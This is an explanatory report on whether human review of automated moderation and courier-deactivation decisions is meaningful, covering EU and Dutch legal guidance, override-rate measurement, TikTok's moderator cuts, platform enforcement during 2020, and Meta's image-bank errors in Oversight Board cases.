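# Human review of automated decisions on media and delivery platforms, and whether it makes anyone accountable

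## What human review is meant to do, and how to tell whether it is real

Social media companies remove more posts and close more accounts than any staff could handle by reading everything, and delivery companies assign orders and suspend couriers in much the same way. Both rely mostly on software, which scores a post against the platform's rules, or a courier against a rating threshold or a fraud pattern, and the score triggers a consequence. The companies usually say that people check the results. Engineers and lawyers call this arrangement human-in-the-loop, meaning that a person takes part in, or can correct, a decision that software prepares or makes.

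European law restricts certain decisions that software makes alone, so a company may avoid the restriction by pointing to a human reviewer. This gives companies a reason to employ reviewers, but may also tempt them to do so in name only. In nominal review, or rubber-stamping, a person is listed as the reviewer or clicks to approve the decision but has no real influence on the outcome. Meaningful human involvement requires a reviewer with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. A user who receives the message "our team has reviewed your account" cannot tell which kind of review took place.

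### A flagged post and a flagged courier

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a user uploads a photograph of an injured protester. A classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a given rule, gives it a high score for graphic violence. Depending on the platform's settings, the post disappears at once or stays up while it waits in a queue. A moderator opens the case, sees the image and the rule it may have broken, and decides whether to keep or remove the post. Removal may also add a penalty to the user's account, and enough penalties close the account. The user can appeal to another reviewer. In the EU, a platform may not decide such an appeal by software alone. If the appeal succeeds, the platform still has to restore the post and cancel any penalty.

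How much a moderator contributes depends on their working conditions. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guide, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), draws on Ben Wagner's research into moderators at a large social network, who were badly paid and typically had a few seconds for each item. Wagner concluded that they were there partly to suggest human agency when there was very little. A moderator may be able to recognise blood in a few seconds, but that is hardly enough time to find out whether the picture documents a news event.

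The same guide gives another invented example, set in the complaints department of a delivery service. A customer complains about a courier and leaves a rating, and an algorithm uses the rating to select complaints for further investigation. A human assessor reads the complaint and judges whether it is specific and serious enough, because a vague one may come from a customer who wants to harass the courier. The service decides only after the assessor's review.

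If the assessor upholds the complaint, the company may block the courier's account until he or she meets some condition, or deactivate it, usually for good. Either way, the income stops. The courier can object and send evidence, such as a photograph of the parcel at the door. A reviewer who accepts the evidence has to get the account reopened, but the courier still loses the income from missed shifts unless the company pays for them.

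The trade publication PPC Land (2026) reported that the Dutch authority fined Uber in August 2026 after finding that the company's software had deactivated drivers between 2018 and 2022 without any human assessment. Uber has appealed.

### Where in the process the person stands

In the complaints example, a person reviews the case before anything happens to the courier. Only this arrangement can prevent a wrongful suspension altogether. It also matters legally when public bodies use software to select people for checks. According to a government letter to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of the Dutch parliament, the Dutch authority concluded that public bodies need no specific legislation for this, provided that any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. Reviewing first causes delay because a person must check every flag, and a video of a real killing stays online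 until someone does.

When review follows a complaint, the software acts first and a person reviews the decision only if someone objects. The reviewer has the affected person's side of the story, which the software lacked. But by then the harm is already under way, and many people do not know that they can ask for a review. PPC Land reported that in a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

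Live correction happens while a system is running, as when a dispatcher moves an order away from a courier with a flat tyre or a remote operator steers a delivery robot around roadworks. In *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, concentrates on real-time oversight. This category includes both live correction and review before a decision has consequences. The EDPS thinks a person can do most at this stage, since the output has not yet taken effect. It also warns that operators need time to react and controls that work, and that their attention declines when errors are rare.

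An audit checks how often the software is wrong across the whole system, which groups of people its errors affect, and whether reviewers ever disagree with it. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. Companies can also have staff check a sample of past decisions. This is cheaper than checking every decision, but the EDPS points out that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. An audit can also lead a company to change a bad threshold without restoring any individual courier's account.

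### What the person is there for

People disagree about whether human review works partly because they want different things from it. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons a lawmaker might want a person involved in an automated decision. The table gives six, with invented platform examples.

| Role | Purpose | Example | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
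| Corrective | Catch errors, adapt a general rule to an unusual case, counter bias | A moderator restores a news photograph that a classifier scored as gore | Power to change the result |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that the affected person can accept or contest | A reviewer tells a courier which deliveries led to a fraud flag | Insight into how the software reached its result |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the affected person as a human being | A courier who faces deactivation explains the situation to someone | Time and freedom to listen |
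| Accountability | Make someone legally or morally responsible | A named manager signs every permanent ban | Power, information, judgement and time, if the blame is to be fair |
| Interface | Help people deal with the software | A support agent types in a complaint and passes on the answer | Access to the system, but no say over the result |
| "Warm body" | Preserve human jobs | A company keeps its dispatchers after routing software takes over their task | Presence |

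One person can fill several of these roles, but the roles need different powers. The support agent in the table may be patient and clear but unable to reopen an account, though to the courier on the phone the call feels like human review. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar case at a government counter, where a clerk can only reply that the computer will not allow anything else.

The other three reasons on their list are resilience (a person takes over when the system breaks down), friction (a person slows the system down) and the "stand-in" role, in which the person's presence is meant to show that somebody has acted on the risks of automation, whether or not anyone has. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop currently serve as stand-ins, which is close to what critics of platforms mean by rubber-stamping.

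Even review that genuinely corrects errors can leave many innocent people accused, as one of their cases shows. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect benefit fraud. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong when no human was involved. When a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap.

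A person added to a system to provide accountability can end up taking the blame for it without having any real control, which the researcher M. C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which role the person is meant to serve, because otherwise nobody can assess whether adding one achieved anything.

### Article 22 and the 2018 test

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It restricts decisions only if they rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Using software to score couriers may therefore fall outside the article, as may a deactivation that a person has properly considered. Losing one's earnings is a significant effect by almost any reading, but it is less clear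 whether the removal of a single post is.

As the law firm Hogan Lovells summarises the three exceptions, an organisation may use automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the individual, if the law permits them, or if the individual has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision.

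Human intervention therefore appears in Article 22 in two places. If a person is meaningfully involved before the decision is made, the decision is not "solely" automated and the restriction does not apply. Intervention afterwards is a safeguard for people affected by decisions that software has lawfully made alone. A company that says it has a reviewer is often claiming that a person was involved before the decision, and whether the restriction applies can depend on that claim.

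Europe's data protection authorities foresaw the problem. Their joint guidelines, which the Article 29 Working Party finalised in 2018 and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed that year, state that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The test has three parts:

- The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.
- The reviewer must consider all the relevant data.
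- The oversight must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture".

The guidelines do not specify how much time is enough or how often a reviewer should disagree. A witness who discussed them before Canadian parliamentarians described reviews in which someone looks over the machine's decision for three to five seconds. The witness called this "quasi-automation", according to evidence published on openparliament.ca.

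The EU's Court of Justice has since narrowed the scope for such arrangements in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which concerned a German credit agency whose scores lenders used to decide on applications. The Dutch government explained in a letter to the Eerste Kamer (2025) that Article 22 covers a decision that depends mainly on an automatically generated probability score, even if a human takes the final step. By the same logic, a fraud score that support staff nearly always follow could count as the decision to deactivate a courier, even if a staff member carries out the deactivation.

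In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reported that the proposal would let a company decide by automated means alone even when a human could make the decision.

### What newer guidance adds

The EDPS paper of September 2025 distinguishes "meaningful" from "effective" oversight, terms that people tend to use interchangeably. Oversight is meaningful when the person is actively involved in a way that improves decisions, and effective when that involvement has a tangible good effect on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm. The definitions overlap a good deal, but the second adds the requirement of a measurable result.

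The EDPS then gives four conditions for effective oversight, drawn from research by Sterz and colleagues. The system must offer a way to intervene, and the operator must have the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected. This last condition goes beyond the 2018 test, and some evidence supports including it. In an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants did not favour fair recommendations over unfair ones and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A platform reviewer who knows that managers want to reduce fraud losses is in a comparable position.

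The EDPS wants companies to presume that a decision is automated when operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Its paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, so a courier could not invoke that presumption in court as law.

The Dutch guidance is more practical. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, opened its consultation in March 2025. Its summary of the replies, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), reports that respondents asked, among other things, what exactly counts as a "decision" and when one significantly affects somebody. The final version, published on 23 July 2025, covers the human assessor, the technology, the process and the organisation's governance. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists manageable workloads, genuine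 authority to override and the monitoring of override rates among the guidance's requirements.

Under the March draft, an assessor should be able to use facts that the algorithm does not have, and to contact the affected person where necessary. The authority sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on what is at stake, but it regards daily quotas as a warning sign. Assessors must also use their permission to overrule the software when the case calls for it, though they can have good reasons not to. Staff at Poland's public employment services received a handbook explaining that the system recorded every change they made. They rarely overruled the algorithm because they feared punishment if they turned out to be wrong.

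To find out whether review is real, the draft suggests starting with the override rate, the share of the software's decisions that reviewers change. This rate is easy to collect, but it doesn't show whether reviewers changed the right decisions. If software flags 1,000 posts and 50 of them broke no rule, a team that overturns 50 flags may have found all the mistakes, or it may have cleared 50 real violations and missed every mistake. The override rate is 5% in both cases. Similarly, a rate near zero could mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers have stopped checking its decisions.

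The draft therefore adds checks that help interpret the number. A company can plant deliberate errors and see whether assessors catch them. It can also mix in random cases that the algorithm did not flag, or have assessors decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output. A checklist that the EDPS (2026) published in May 2026 similarly includes the error detection rate alongside override frequency as a measure of oversight, as well as regular reports to management.

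### Accountability and five questions

A company can pass most of these tests and still leave nobody answerable when something goes wrong. In the rest of this report, accountability for platforms has four parts. Someone can trace the failure to the flag, rule or person that produced it. Someone can explain it to the user or courier in terms they can respond to. The company corrects it, both for that person and in the system that made the mistake. And whoever was responsible bears the consequences.

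Some of these parts can easily be present without the others. The Dutch draft describes a manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that the system has attached it to the wrong person. The manager can trace and explain the mistake, but has never received instructions for changing anything in the system, so the error remains uncorrected. The consequences of an error can also fall on the wrong person, as when a company disciplines a moderator for a mistake that a quota of a few seconds per post made almost certain. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens insists that the organisation, not the assessor, remain responsible for the process as a whole.

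For any single case on a platform, five questions bring most of this out:

1. Did a person look before the harm began, or only after the post was gone or the income had stopped?
2. What information did that person have, and how much time?
3. What authority did they have to overrule the software, and could they use it without fear of punishment?
4. Did their verdict take effect, so that the post reappeared or the account worked again?
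5. Does a record prove it, such as a log that shows who looked, when, at what, and what changed as a result?

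## What moderators catch, and what happened when they were sent home in 2020

Software chooses most of what a moderator sees. Ali Law, TikTok's public policy director for northern Europe, told British MPs in March 2026 that users upload about 100 million videos a day and that automated systems scan each one on upload. If a video later passes certain view counts, the systems check it again and refer some cases to a person (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry*, 2026). *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them by automated detection. People therefore made at most about 5.6 million of the removals, and they also reviewed an unknown number of videos that they left up.

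Clyde (2021) pointed out in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that software decides which posts look suspicious, and which of those to remove at once, before a moderator decides anything. The moderator then ticks boxes that correspond to the platform's removal policies. Moderators can therefore reverse a wrong flag only if the video reaches their queue, and many wrongly flagged videos never do.

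### A shift at TikTok

Several of TikTok's London moderators have described the job to journalists since the company announced cuts to their department in 2025. In *Why UK TikTok employees are considering legal action as whistleblowers speak out*, Wootton-Cane interviews one who at some point had to watch 1,200 videos a day. Over an eight-hour day without breaks, that is 24 seconds per video, including the time to record a decision.

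Software also tracks the moderators' "utilisation rate". It penalises them if they do not move the mouse or interact with the screen within a fixed time, whatever the video shows. These statistics feed into grades, which determine bonuses, so a moderator who stops to work out what a teenager means by a string of emojis may lose money. One moderator knew colleagues who had given up their breaks to get a better grade. *Power Echoes* (2026) reviews earlier research suggesting that moderators with heavy workloads may focus too much on some kinds of violation and become less sensitive to others.

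The moderators gave examples of the software's mistakes. A gun-detection model flags people who make a gun shape with their fingers, and a blood-detection model flags stains on a wall. A person can clear these false positives at a glance. The software also misses violations, for instance when commenters use certain emojis to get around the rules. Another moderator said that 90% of the content she handled came from children, many of them clearly under 13, and that most of these videos referred to suicide. She thought judging them took human emotion. These moderators were in dispute with TikTok, and their examples show what kinds of mistakes reach a moderator but not how common each kind is.

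Lynda Ouazar worked at TikTok for three years, first as a moderator and then in quality control, where she reviewed the work of moderators at outside agencies. In an interview with Sky News, summarised by HotNews.ro in *„Ești monitorizat de AI toată ziua”*, she said that AI monitored staff all day and that missing a target could affect their bonus, pay and job security. TikTok rejects her wider allegations of bullying and union-busting. The company tells moderators to take breaks when they need them and offers a mental health platform.

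By her account, the staff who audited the agencies worked under much the same pressure as the people they audited. She and the other moderators mention targets for speed and activity but no required accuracy rate. Even where a company sets one, an audit of this kind mainly measures whether the moderator and the quality controller agree. If both misread a rule in the same way, the decision counts as correct. The major platforms compile their own error rates under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and HotNews.ro also reported that TikTok's are the lowest.

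Many of the outside agencies employ people in poorer countries. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024), some moderators in Colombia working for the outsourcing company Teleperformance earned as little as £235 a month in 2022, while moderators in the UK earned about £2,000. The Bureau also described impossible performance targets, punitive salary deductions and extensive surveillance. TikTok said at the time that it was expanding its wellness services for moderators.

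London staff worry that moderators abroad may not know enough local context to judge a video. But software trained mainly on widely spoken languages does badly in others. The digital rights group EFF cites leaked documents showing that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language posts 77% of the time. A platform's rules, a classifier, an agency's targets and one moderator's click may all contribute to a wrong removal, and the user usually sees none of them.

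### YouTube in the spring of 2020

In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, YouTube and Facebook sent reviewers home and relied more on software. This was a natural experiment, in which an event outside the companies' control changes one part of a system and researchers can compare the results before and after. The comparison is imperfect because the companies made other changes in the same weeks.

YouTube normally uses software to find suspicious videos and people to judge them. Its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) states that every quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that the software flagged. This is a rare direct figure for what moderators catch, but YouTube did not say how many flagged videos the reviewers examined in total, so nobody outside the company can calculate the share they cleared.

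With far fewer reviewers, YouTube chose to let its software remove many more videos rather than limit removals to what the remaining staff had time to check. It knew that some of these videos broke no rule. Removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020). Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, and reinstatements after appeal from 41,000 to 161,000.

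Before the change, YouTube reversed about a quarter of the removals that creators appealed, and afterwards it reversed about half. This suggests that the removals had become less accurate, because the success rate should have fallen if creators had only become quicker to complain.

Creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals, and those who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so the appeals don't establish that half of all removals were wrong. The mistakes that YouTube confirmed on appeal rose from 0.7% to about 1.4% of removals, but many creators with a good case may never have appealed. YouTube had also decided not to issue strikes, its account penalties, when software removed a video without human review, unless it was very confident that the video broke the rules. That protected creators from the worst effects of a mistake but gave them less reason to contest one.

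The missing reviewers were not the only reason for the jump in removals:

- YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.
- The first quarter of 2020 may have been unusually quiet. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives 8,988,500 removals for the second quarter of 2019. Against that figure the rise is 27%, not 87%.
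- People who were stuck at home may have uploaded more.
- The counts are not entirely consistent. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that in June 2020 YouTube stopped including appeals against other actions, such as age restrictions, in its total. Creators also have 30 days to appeal, as Google's *Transparency Report* explains, so some appeals in each quarter concern videos from the one before.

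The lower threshold is the hardest of these to separate from the absence of reviewers. YouTube can normally let its software flag videos broadly because people check the results. Without reviewers, flagging just as broadly takes down videos that break no rules.

By September YouTube was bringing more reviewers back. Neal Mohan, the company's chief product officer, had told the Financial Times that the machines could not be as precise as people (Tubefilter, 2020).

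### Facebook and Instagram in the same months

Facebook, by contrast, took down much less in some categories. Rosen (2020) explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* that the company relies heavily on people to review posts about suicide, self-injury and child exploitation. Their work also improves the software that finds identical or nearly identical copies of such posts, so with fewer reviewers Facebook lost some of its ability to find copies.

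The table combines Facebook's own figures, from that report and Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020), with earlier numbers from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). The last two rows come from *Facebook’s Transparency Reporting Continues to Obscure the Scope and Impact* (2020), a critique by the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism.

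| Posts | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: action on suicide and self-injury | 1.3 million | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
| Instagram: action on child nudity and sexual exploitation | about 1 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
| Facebook: action on violent and graphic content | 25.4 million | 15.1 million | 19.2 million |
| Facebook: action on hate speech | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
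| Facebook: hate speech decisions appealed | 1.2 million | 29,900 | 41,000 |
| Facebook: hate speech restored without an appeal | 59,100 | 145,800 | 232,400 |

Action on suicide and self-injury posts on Instagram fell by almost four fifths and then recovered completely. The recovery strengthens the case for human reviewers, since a long-term decline would not have reversed within three months. Rosen wrote in November that the company still had fewer reviewers than usual but gave them the most sensitive content first, including suicide and child nudity. Better software may also have contributed to the recovery.

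The figures for Facebook itself are harder to interpret. The number of suicide and self-injury posts it acted on fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 911,000 in the second. But it had already fallen from 5 million in the last quarter of 2019, and reviewers were still working for most of the first quarter. A lower number can also mean that people shared fewer harmful posts. Facebook usually checks this by estimating prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts, but it made no such estimate for violent content or adult nudity in the second quarter.

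By contrast, the number of hate speech posts Facebook acted on rose. Facebook attributed the rise to better detection in English and to extending its software to more languages, including Spanish, Arabic and Burmese. The number stayed high after some reviewers returned, which fits that explanation.

Users lost most of their ability to appeal. Although removals for hate speech more than doubled, appeals fell by more than 97% because Facebook often did not offer one. Facebook had told the US Senate that users may see either "Request Review" or "Disagree with Decision". The second only sends feedback. In July 2020 the company said it would use such feedback to improve its accuracy but probably would not look at the post again. But Rosen wrote in August that staff had reviewed many of these complaints.

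Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter. EFF compared how many posts Instagram restored after removing them as child nudity or sexual exploitation. In the first quarter, Instagram restored 16,200 of these posts after appeals. In the second, it removed about half as many and restored 10. The software is very unlikely to have become several hundred times more accurate in three months. EFF concluded that far more wrongly removed posts stayed down.

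YouTube kept its appeals open and assigned extra staff to them, so its mistakes showed up in the statistics. Facebook's numbers were low mostly because so few people could appeal. Facebook restored more hate speech posts on its own initiative, but ADL complained that it did not explain why.

Like YouTube, Facebook then wanted its reviewers back. In November 2020, more than 200 of its moderators signed an open letter accusing the company of "needlessly risking" lives by forcing them to return to the office, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV (2020).

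### TikTok's cuts in Berlin and London

The reviewers sent home in 2020 were away for some months, but TikTok is now replacing many of its own permanently. Eurofound (2025), an EU agency, recorded that the company planned to cut around 165 of its roughly 400 jobs in Berlin, 150 of them in trust and safety. AI would take over part of the work and outside companies would do the rest. TikTok said this would make its processes more efficient. The union ver.di called strikes in July and September 2025 and argued in its strike statement, published in The Left Berlin's *TikTok refuses to take responsibility* (2025), that working conditions at the outside companies were significantly worse.

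ZNetwork's *Workers at Germany's TikTok Go on Strike* quotes Hannah, a Berlin moderator, on videos that combine thin bodies with weight-loss tips. She recognises at once that they glorify eating disorders, and says AI can't because it doesn't understand context. That is probably too strong as a general claim about current AI. Users need to know how often TikTok's software misses such videos compared with Hannah and her colleagues.

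TikTok announced hundreds of job cuts in London on 22 August 2025, a week before moderators were due to vote on forming a union. Law told MPs in March 2026 that the company had completed the cuts at the end of 2025. About 400 moderators lost their jobs, according to Antena 3's *„Cea mai periculoasă muncă de pe internet”*, which retells a report in The Guardian. Former employees have taken TikTok to an employment tribunal for unfair dismissal and union-busting. The company calls the claim baseless and says the cuts were part of a global reorganisation. In an open letter, *Unions and online safety campaigners call on MPs to stop TikTok*, the British union federation TUC and its allies asked Parliament to investigate.

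The public has not seen the evidence behind TikTok's case. In November 2025 Law wrote to the committee that the changes would make moderation faster and more effective. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, replied that TikTok had presented no credible data, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025). At the March hearing Law said that the company tests every such change before making it and had shared some of the data with Ofcom, the British regulator. He also said that some of the people who lost their jobs had labelled content for AI, and others had trained teams to interpret TikTok's guidelines. By cutting the trainers, TikTok lost some of the people who helped moderators apply its rules consistently, although Law said it had built up other resources.

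One clear benefit he named is that moderators now see 76% less of the most graphic violent and sexual material. Nobody should have to watch this material if software can remove it correctly.

TikTok (2026) told the committee that it removed 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, up from 153 million a year earlier. It removed 93% of them before anyone had watched them, up from 80.1%. These percentages cover only removed videos, so they leave out harmful videos that nobody found and include as successes any innocent ones that software deleted on upload. The cuts were also still under way for much of that quarter, so the figures are weak evidence of what followed.

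At the same hearing, MPs raised a police report that sexual abuse offenders had used virtual gifts on TikTok livestreams to reward children for acts such as doing handstands in a skirt. Daniel Zeichner, a member of the committee, said that a human being would have spotted this instantly. Law answered that only automation could handle 100 million uploads a day. He is right that people cannot watch everything. At 24 seconds per video, that would take more than 83,000 moderators working eight-hour shifts every day. But TikTok could address Zeichner's objection with far fewer people by having them review more of the livestreams in which children receive gifts.

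TikTok still employs moderators, but increasingly in other countries. Wootton-Cane saw screenshots of internal job advertisements for moderators in Morocco. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reported in August 2026 that layoffs at TikTok and Meta were affecting hundreds of moderators in Ireland and Spain, while the companies turned to AI and moved part of the work elsewhere.

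### Whether people correct the machine's mistakes

If fewer people review more of the software's decisions, it matters a lot whether they disagree with it when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, makes them less likely to disagree. To measure this bias, researchers need to know in advance which suggestions are wrong.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tests how people who report illegal posts under the Digital Services Act respond to wrong AI advice. Participants with AI assistance received correct advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on another. For some, the wrong advice was a near miss, such as the section of the German criminal code on incitement to crime instead of the one on incitement to hatred. Others received a category that was too broad or had no legal relevance. The researchers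 measured whether people chose the right category and, if not, how far off they were. They expected near misses to be more likely to cause automation bias because they look plausible. If so, a test that uses only obvious errors could overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes.

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), participants checked labels that an AI had already assigned and could correct them. The researchers distinguished undercorrection, where someone leaves a wrong label in place, from overcorrection, where someone changes a right one. Participants showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors to save work. Those who saw three errors at the start overcorrected slightly more, but this may have been due to chance.

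Attitudes to AI made a clearer difference. The half of the participants who liked AI least changed more labels, including more correct ones, but they were more accurate overall because they missed fewer of the AI's errors. Better software would probably shrink this advantage, since sceptics would have fewer errors to find and more correct labels to change by mistake. Reviewing 1,200 videos a day is much more taxing than a laboratory task, so neither experiment shows how many errors a working moderator misses.

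### What an override rate can show

An override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers changed the right decisions. Suppose software flags 10,000 posts for removal and is wrong about 1,000 of them. Reviewers overturn 30% of the wrong flags and 2% of the right ones. They correct 300 errors, but they also clear 180 of the 9,000 posts that broke a rule, and they approve the removal of 700 posts that didn't.

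The reviewers have overturned 480 of 10,000 flags, an override rate of 4.8%. Two very different teams could produce the same rate:

| Reviewers | Wrong flags | Errors corrected | Violations wrongly cleared | Innocent posts still down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team in the example | 1,000 | 300 | 180 | 700 |
| Perfect reviewers with better software | 480 | 480 | 0 | 0 |
| People who overturn flags at random | 1,000 | 48 | 432 | 952 |

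The software made 1,000 wrong decisions. After the first team's review, 880 remained (700 plus 180), a 12% reduction. The random reviewers left 1,384, so the platform would have done better without them.

The override rate is a mixture of three quantities. If *e* is the share of flags that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong flags that reviewers overturn and *w* the share of right flags that they overturn, then:

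override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

In the example, this is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.048. The company observes only the result, and many combinations of the three quantities would produce it.

The Dutch authority suggests planting deliberate errors. By mixing posts with known answers into the queue, a company can estimate *c* and *w* directly and then calculate how often the software is wrong: *e* = (0.048 − 0.02) / (0.30 − 0.02) = 0.10. This works only if reviewers do not recognise the planted posts and find them about as difficult as real ones. If the company plants easy cases, such as finger guns, it will overestimate how well its reviewers handle harder ones.

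Without planted posts, override rates are more useful for comparing reviewers or periods. If a company assigns posts to reviewers at random and, over thousands of posts, one reviewer overturns 1% of the software's decisions and another overturns 9%, at least one of them is making many mistakes. If the rate falls sharply in the week after a new speed target, while the software and the mix of posts stay the same, reviewers have probably stopped looking closely. Override rates don't cover harmful posts that the software never flagged.

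The 700 uncorrected errors can also affect later removals and appeals. YouTube uses human review to train its software. On a platform that does the same, those posts may enter the training data as confirmed violations, and the software may then remove similar posts with more confidence. The company's log will show that a person reviewed each of the 700 posts, even if the review took 24 seconds, and a user who appeals has to argue against two decisions instead of one.

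## Facebook and Instagram: copied errors, wrongful bans and fewer reviewers

A reviewer's mistake can also spread without entering any training data. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, keeps banks of images that its reviewers have judged to break the rules, and its software uses similarity matching to find copies. The software converts each image into a short numerical fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the fingerprints in the bank. A reviewer who helps add an image to a bank therefore decides about every copy of it, including any that people posted years ago or will post later.

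Much of what outsiders know about these banks comes from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations.

### A cartoon in the wrong bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in a comment. The cartoon imitated the crest of the National Police but showed three officers beating someone on the ground, with a motto that Meta translated as "Baton and Kick". Software removed the comment in January 2022. According to Meta's explanation in the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a reviewer had mistakenly added the picture to an image bank for criminal organisations, and the comment matched it.

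To prevent such mistakes, Meta requires two reviewers to agree before an image enters a bank of this type. If each reviewer misjudges one harmless image in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misjudge only one in 10,000. But people with the same training and time pressure tend to misread the same pictures, and a crest with violent figures can look like a gang's emblem to anyone who doesn't know the original. Meta's explanation doesn't specify whether two reviewers misread the cartoon or the safeguard failed in some other way.

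When the user appealed, Meta kept the comment down but changed the reason from its rule on dangerous organisations to its rule on incitement to violence. Meta later admitted that both decisions were wrong. Reviewers granted 210 of the 215 appeals over removed copies of the cartoon. The appeal in the case that reached the Board was one of the five they rejected.

Human review worked well judged by those appeals, but each successful appeal restored only one post. The cartoon stayed in the bank, so the software could go on removing copies while reviewers were restoring them. The number of successful appeals triggered an automatic alert to Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed the user's post, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta did not restore the remaining posts or cancel the penalties on the accounts until then.

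Meta told the Board how many posts it had removed but barred the Board from publishing the number, saying it did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. If Facebook users appealed as rarely as YouTube creators did in 2020, in fewer than 3% of cases, 215 appeals would imply more than 7,000 removals, though the true figure could be far from that.

A bank can cause many wrongful removals even when reviewers are careful. Suppose, hypothetically, that reviewers add 1,000 images to it and are right about 990 of them. Each of the 990 has 20 copies on the platform, while each of the ten harmless images has 500. The software then removes 19,800 posts correctly and 5,000 wrongly, so about a fifth of the removals are mistakes even though the reviewers were 99% accurate. Harmless images may well have more copies, because ordinary users share a political cartoon openly, while criminals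 have a reason to alter their pictures to avoid a match.

The same mechanism also multiplies correct decisions. Once reviewers have banked a video of child abuse, software can remove copies without anyone having to watch it again. Meta can also bank harmless images so that its software ignores them. But mistakes may spread beyond one company. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, noted in its comment on the case that Meta and other companies share a hash database for finding terrorist content, but it could not tell whether Meta keeps those hashes apart from its own banks (CDT, 2022).

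The Board asked Meta to re-examine banked images that attract many successful appeals, to set a time limit for removing mistakes, and to publish error rates. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that it expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against an image after a small number of successful appeals so that reviewers can look at it again. This feature would probably have stopped the removals of the cartoon long before the 210th successful appeal. For some banks, Meta already identified images with high appeal rates within 48 hours.

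Meta refused to publish the error rates, saying that figures for individual banks could confuse people and would not give a complete picture. It also said that no single team ran all the banks, so it could not apply one solution everywhere. This helps explain why the cartoon stayed in the bank even though the reviewers who heard the appeals could see the mistake and the engineers had the alert.

### Forty-five flags and two reviewers

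In the second case, software flagged a possible violation and people had to decide whether it was one. In May 2023 a small news outlet in Pakistan posted a ten-minute video of a politician addressing parliament. He described a supposed Egyptian tradition of sacrificing people to control the Nile's floods, and argued that Pakistan would not recover until public officials, including himself, were "hanged". People shared the post about 20,000 times.

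The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) recounts that Meta's software flagged the video 45 times between June and September. Ordinary reviewers looked at only two of the resulting reports. The first reviewer found no violation, and the second decided that the video broke the rule on violence and incitement.

Meta allows threatening language when someone shares it to inform others, as a news outlet does. The public rules did not include this exception at the time, but the reviewers' internal guidelines did, so the second reviewer had the relevant rule and still made the wrong decision. Meta told the Board that reviewers who handle large volumes struggle to tell real threats from rhetoric.

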